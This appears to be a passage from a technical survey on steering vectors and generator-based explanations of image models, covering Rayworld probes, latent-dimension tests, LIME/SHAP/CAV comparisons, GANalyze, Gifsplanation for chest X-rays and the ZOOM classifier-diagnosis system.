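In the version of the game without flipping, the probe could read the board perfectly, but every editor failed. A piece's square always determines its colour in this version, so a probe can get the colour from the list of moves, and the transformer doesn't have to represent colour separately.

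In Rayworld, linear steering could make the probe read exactly the new position, but the disc didn't move in the predicted frame. A direction that is good for reading an attribute can be poor for changing it, so Brodjian and colleagues also tried the direction in which the average activations shift as the disc's position changes, the counterpart of a difference of means. This failed too, with a best score of −0.02.

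The inverse map worked, so there were activations that would move the disc. The researchers suggest that the transformer's early layers shift the recent frames and its later layers gradually refine a picture of the next one, without ever calculating the disc's coordinates. When they fed the activations from each layer directly to the output layer, a rough version of the next frame appeared after the third of eight blocks. The inverse map also began to work there, so it probably succeeds by writing a half-finished picture into the activations.

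A model may still be controllable when a steering vector fails. Successful control also doesn't show that the model represents the world in the terms used to control it. For example, the inverse map lets a person move a disc by specifying its coordinates, even though the transformer may not represent the disc's position as coordinates.

Training can make a model easier to steer. In another experiment, the researchers drew each frame from a different viewpoint, and the transformer received the viewpoint only after it had formed its representation of the scene, so that representation had to work for any viewpoint. In a version with eight brightness values per frame, this raised the score for linear steering from +0.21 to +0.55 and for gradient steering from −0.07 to +0.42. These results come from small transformers that predict sequences and may not carry over to GANs or autoencoders.

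### Replies, and tests that would help

One reply is that an explanation only has to answer the question someone asked. A user who wants to make a melon look fresh may not care about other ways of doing it. This is a good defence of the two answers about dimensions 239 and 922, but it doesn't support the claim that rot depends on those dimensions.

Another reply is that the vector may follow a route the model normally uses. We can test this by checking whether real fresh and rotten frames differ in the chosen dimensions. In the decoder with the hidden route, real melons differ in z₁ but not in z₂, so the test would show that the vector (0, 3) is suspicious. For the watermelon autoencoder, the test requires only the average values of dimensions 239 and 922 in each group.

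Four further tests would address different weaknesses in the argument:

| Test | What it would show |
|---|---|
| In real rotten frames, set the chosen dimensions to their average values in fresh frames | Whether rot needs those dimensions |
| Add random vectors of the same length as v | Whether the direction matters, or any large change makes a melon look spoiled |
| Steer new images that played no part in choosing the vector or its settings | Whether the result depends on a few favourable pictures |
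| Repeat the experiment on a second dataset | Whether the finding is about rot or about one video |

González Mora and colleagues report no removal test, random vectors or second dataset. A removal test should remove dimensions together as well as separately, because a decoder may be able to produce the same attribute from more than one dimension. In the example where mould depends on the larger of z₁ and z₂, removing either one has no effect, but removing both eliminates the mould.

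A second dataset may also require a new autoencoder, if the first can't reconstruct other melons. Dimension 239 of the new model would be unrelated to dimension 239 of the old one. The method, or a general finding such as "a few dimensions are enough", could still carry over.

### LIME, SHAP and concept activation vectors

González Mora and colleagues compare their method with three established ways of explaining classifiers. The methods differ in what they change and what they report:

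| Method | What it changes | What it reports |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Parts of the input image | A score for each part, from a simple model fitted to the classifier's responses |
| SHAP | Parts of the input image, in many combinations | Each part's average contribution to the classifier's output |
| Concept activation vector | The classifier's internal activations, by a very small step | How fast the class score changes in the direction of a concept |
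| Steering vector | The generator's latent representation | A new image, and the size of each component |

Concept activation vectors are the most similar method to steering vectors. To test whether a zebra classifier responds to stripes, a researcher collects images with and without stripes, trains a linear classifier to separate their activations in the network, and takes the vector normal to its decision boundary. InterFaceGAN does the same in a latent space. The sensitivity to stripes is the dot product of this vector with the gradient of the zebra score. If the vector is (0.6, 0.8) and the gradient is (2, 1), the sensitivity is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. The method needs no generator, but it gives only a number and doesn't show how a step in that direction would change an image.

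LIME and SHAP intervene on the classifier's input, whereas steering intervenes in the model. González Mora and colleagues exaggerate this difference by saying that LIME and SHAP only observe which features matter.

SHAP's calculation could help to rank latent dimensions. In the example where mould depends on the larger of z₁ and z₂, changing both from 0 to 1 adds 10 to the mould. Whichever dimension changes first contributes 10, and the other contributes nothing, so averaging over both orders gives each a score of 5. Raising only one dimension in a fresh melon would give it a score of 10, while lowering only one in a rotten melon would give it a score of 0. SHAP's scores add up to the full change and show that the two dimensions are equally important, but they don't show that either one alone is enough to produce the full change.

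### What makes a picture memorable

A generator can also help explain another model, as StylEx does for classifiers. Here the claim is that a classifier responds to a visible change, and researchers can measure that response directly. How the generator produced the change matters less, so this use avoids much of the difficulty with the argument from control to explanation.

Goetschalckx, Andonian and colleagues (2019), in *GANalyze*, used this approach to study memorability, which is hard to define visually. Their rating model was MemNet, a network that predicts how likely people are to remember a picture. They searched for one direction v in BigGAN's latent space that minimises the average of

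(M(g(z + αv)) − M(g(z)) − α)²

where M is MemNet's score. A strength of 0.1 should therefore raise the score by 0.1. On 7,500 test images, the score rose by 0.68 for each unit of α, less than the target of 1 but a consistent effect.

The pictures MemNet scored as more memorable tended to have larger, more central and rounder objects, simpler backgrounds and brighter colours. These differences explain MemNet's scores, but not necessarily what people remember. To test this, Goetschalckx and colleagues showed online participants a series of pictures for 0.6 seconds each and asked them to press a key when one repeated. Raising the strength from −0.2 to 0.2 roughly doubled the odds that a participant would recognise a repeated picture. The changes didn't make it easier to tell the generated pictures from real photographs, so the effect probably wasn't due to pictures looking strange.

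They also trained a direction that only enlarged the object, and chose its strengths to give a similar enlargement. Over its full range, this direction raised the odds of recognition by only about 19%, so size seems to account for a small part of the effect. A direction for attractiveness raised the odds by about a third over the same range of strengths as the memorability direction.

The experiment with people extends the explanation from MemNet to human memory by showing that the full set of changes made BigGAN's pictures easier to remember. The separate contributions of roundness, colour and simplicity remain uncertain because all three changed together.

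### What an X-ray classifier looks at

Cohen, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift*, explain chest X-ray classifiers with an autoencoder trained separately from them. For each X-ray, they compute

z_λ = z + λ · ∂C(g(z))/∂z

where C is the classifier's score for a disease and λ is the strength. The gradient gives a new direction for every image, so there is no global steering vector. Decoding z_λ for a range of strengths produces a short video in which the features behind the prediction fade or grow.

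Changing the pixels directly along the gradient would give an adversarial perturbation that nobody could see. The decoder prevents this by limiting the changes to those it can produce. Cohen and colleagues used a latent representation of 4,608 numbers. With too many numbers, the changes were patchy and seemed unrelated to the disease, and with too few, the ribs disappeared.

Two radiologists, one of whom appears to be a co-author, examined 240 predictions, half of them wrong. They saw each prediction once with ordinary heatmaps and once with the video. On a five-point scale, the video raised their confidence in correct predictions by 0.15 points on average. Their confidence in wrong predictions did not clearly change (it rose by 0.04), so the video did not help them overall to notice when the classifier was wrong.

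*The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023) breaks these results down by disease. The videos were most useful for masses, where confidence rose by 0.25 for correct predictions and fell by 0.15 for wrong ones. In some wrong predictions, the classifier had mistaken a port, an implanted medical device, for a mass, and the video showed this by shrinking the port.

One radiologist also thought that the classifier sometimes predicted a pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, because the image showed a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat the condition. If the radiologist is right, removing the tube from the image would lower the classifier's score. The tube would then explain the classifier's prediction but not the disease, since removing it from the patient would not cure the lung.

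The videos can also miss features that the classifier uses. For X-rays labelled with a disease, encoding and decoding the image without steering lowered the classifier's score by an average of 0.12. The autoencoder had evidently lost some of these features, so no video made with it can show them.

### Testing a classifier without a test set

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-shot Model Diagnosis*, present ZOOM, a system that searches for a classifier's weaknesses without labelled test images. A user types a list of attributes, such as "bangs" and "lipstick", and ZOOM works as follows:

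1. It uses StyleCLIP's method to find a steering vector in style space for each attribute.
2. It generates a face and adds the vectors, each with its own strength.
3. It adjusts the strengths by gradient descent to change the classifier's answer. Penalties discourage changes to the overall picture and to the attribute that the classifier is supposed to detect.
4. To score a single attribute, it repeats the search with only that vector and averages the change in the classifier's output over many faces.

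To test the scores, Luo and colleagues deliberately trained a biased age classifier. Its training set contained 10,000 images of young people with bangs, 10,000 of older people without them, and 100 of each of the other two combinations. ZOOM correctly gave bangs the highest score. But bangs predicted age 99% of the time, so the test doesn't show whether ZOOM can find weaker biases.

Combining attributes made the search more effective. With five attributes, it changed an ordinary age classifier's prediction for 62% of faces. Adding beard, smile and lipstick attributes raised this to 91%. The researchers then trained the classifier on such counterfactual images. The share of images for which it kept its original prediction after 25 search steps rose from 19.5% before this training to 97.4% after it. Its accuracy on real celebrity photographs barely changed, from 86.1% to 86.3%, so most of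 the improvement was on the kind of image used in the extra training.

ZOOM can test only attributes that the user thinks of and the generator can draw. It also uses CLIP both to find the steering vectors and to check that they don't change other attributes, so an association that CLIP has learned could affect both steps. When the researchers repeated the test for bangs with AttGAN, a generator trained with labels to separate attributes, bangs again had the highest score, but the other attributes scored lower than in ZOOM. The researchers think this is because AttGAN separates attributes better. Some of ZOOM's smaller scores may therefore reflect side effects of its steering vectors rather than the classifier's response to the named attribute.
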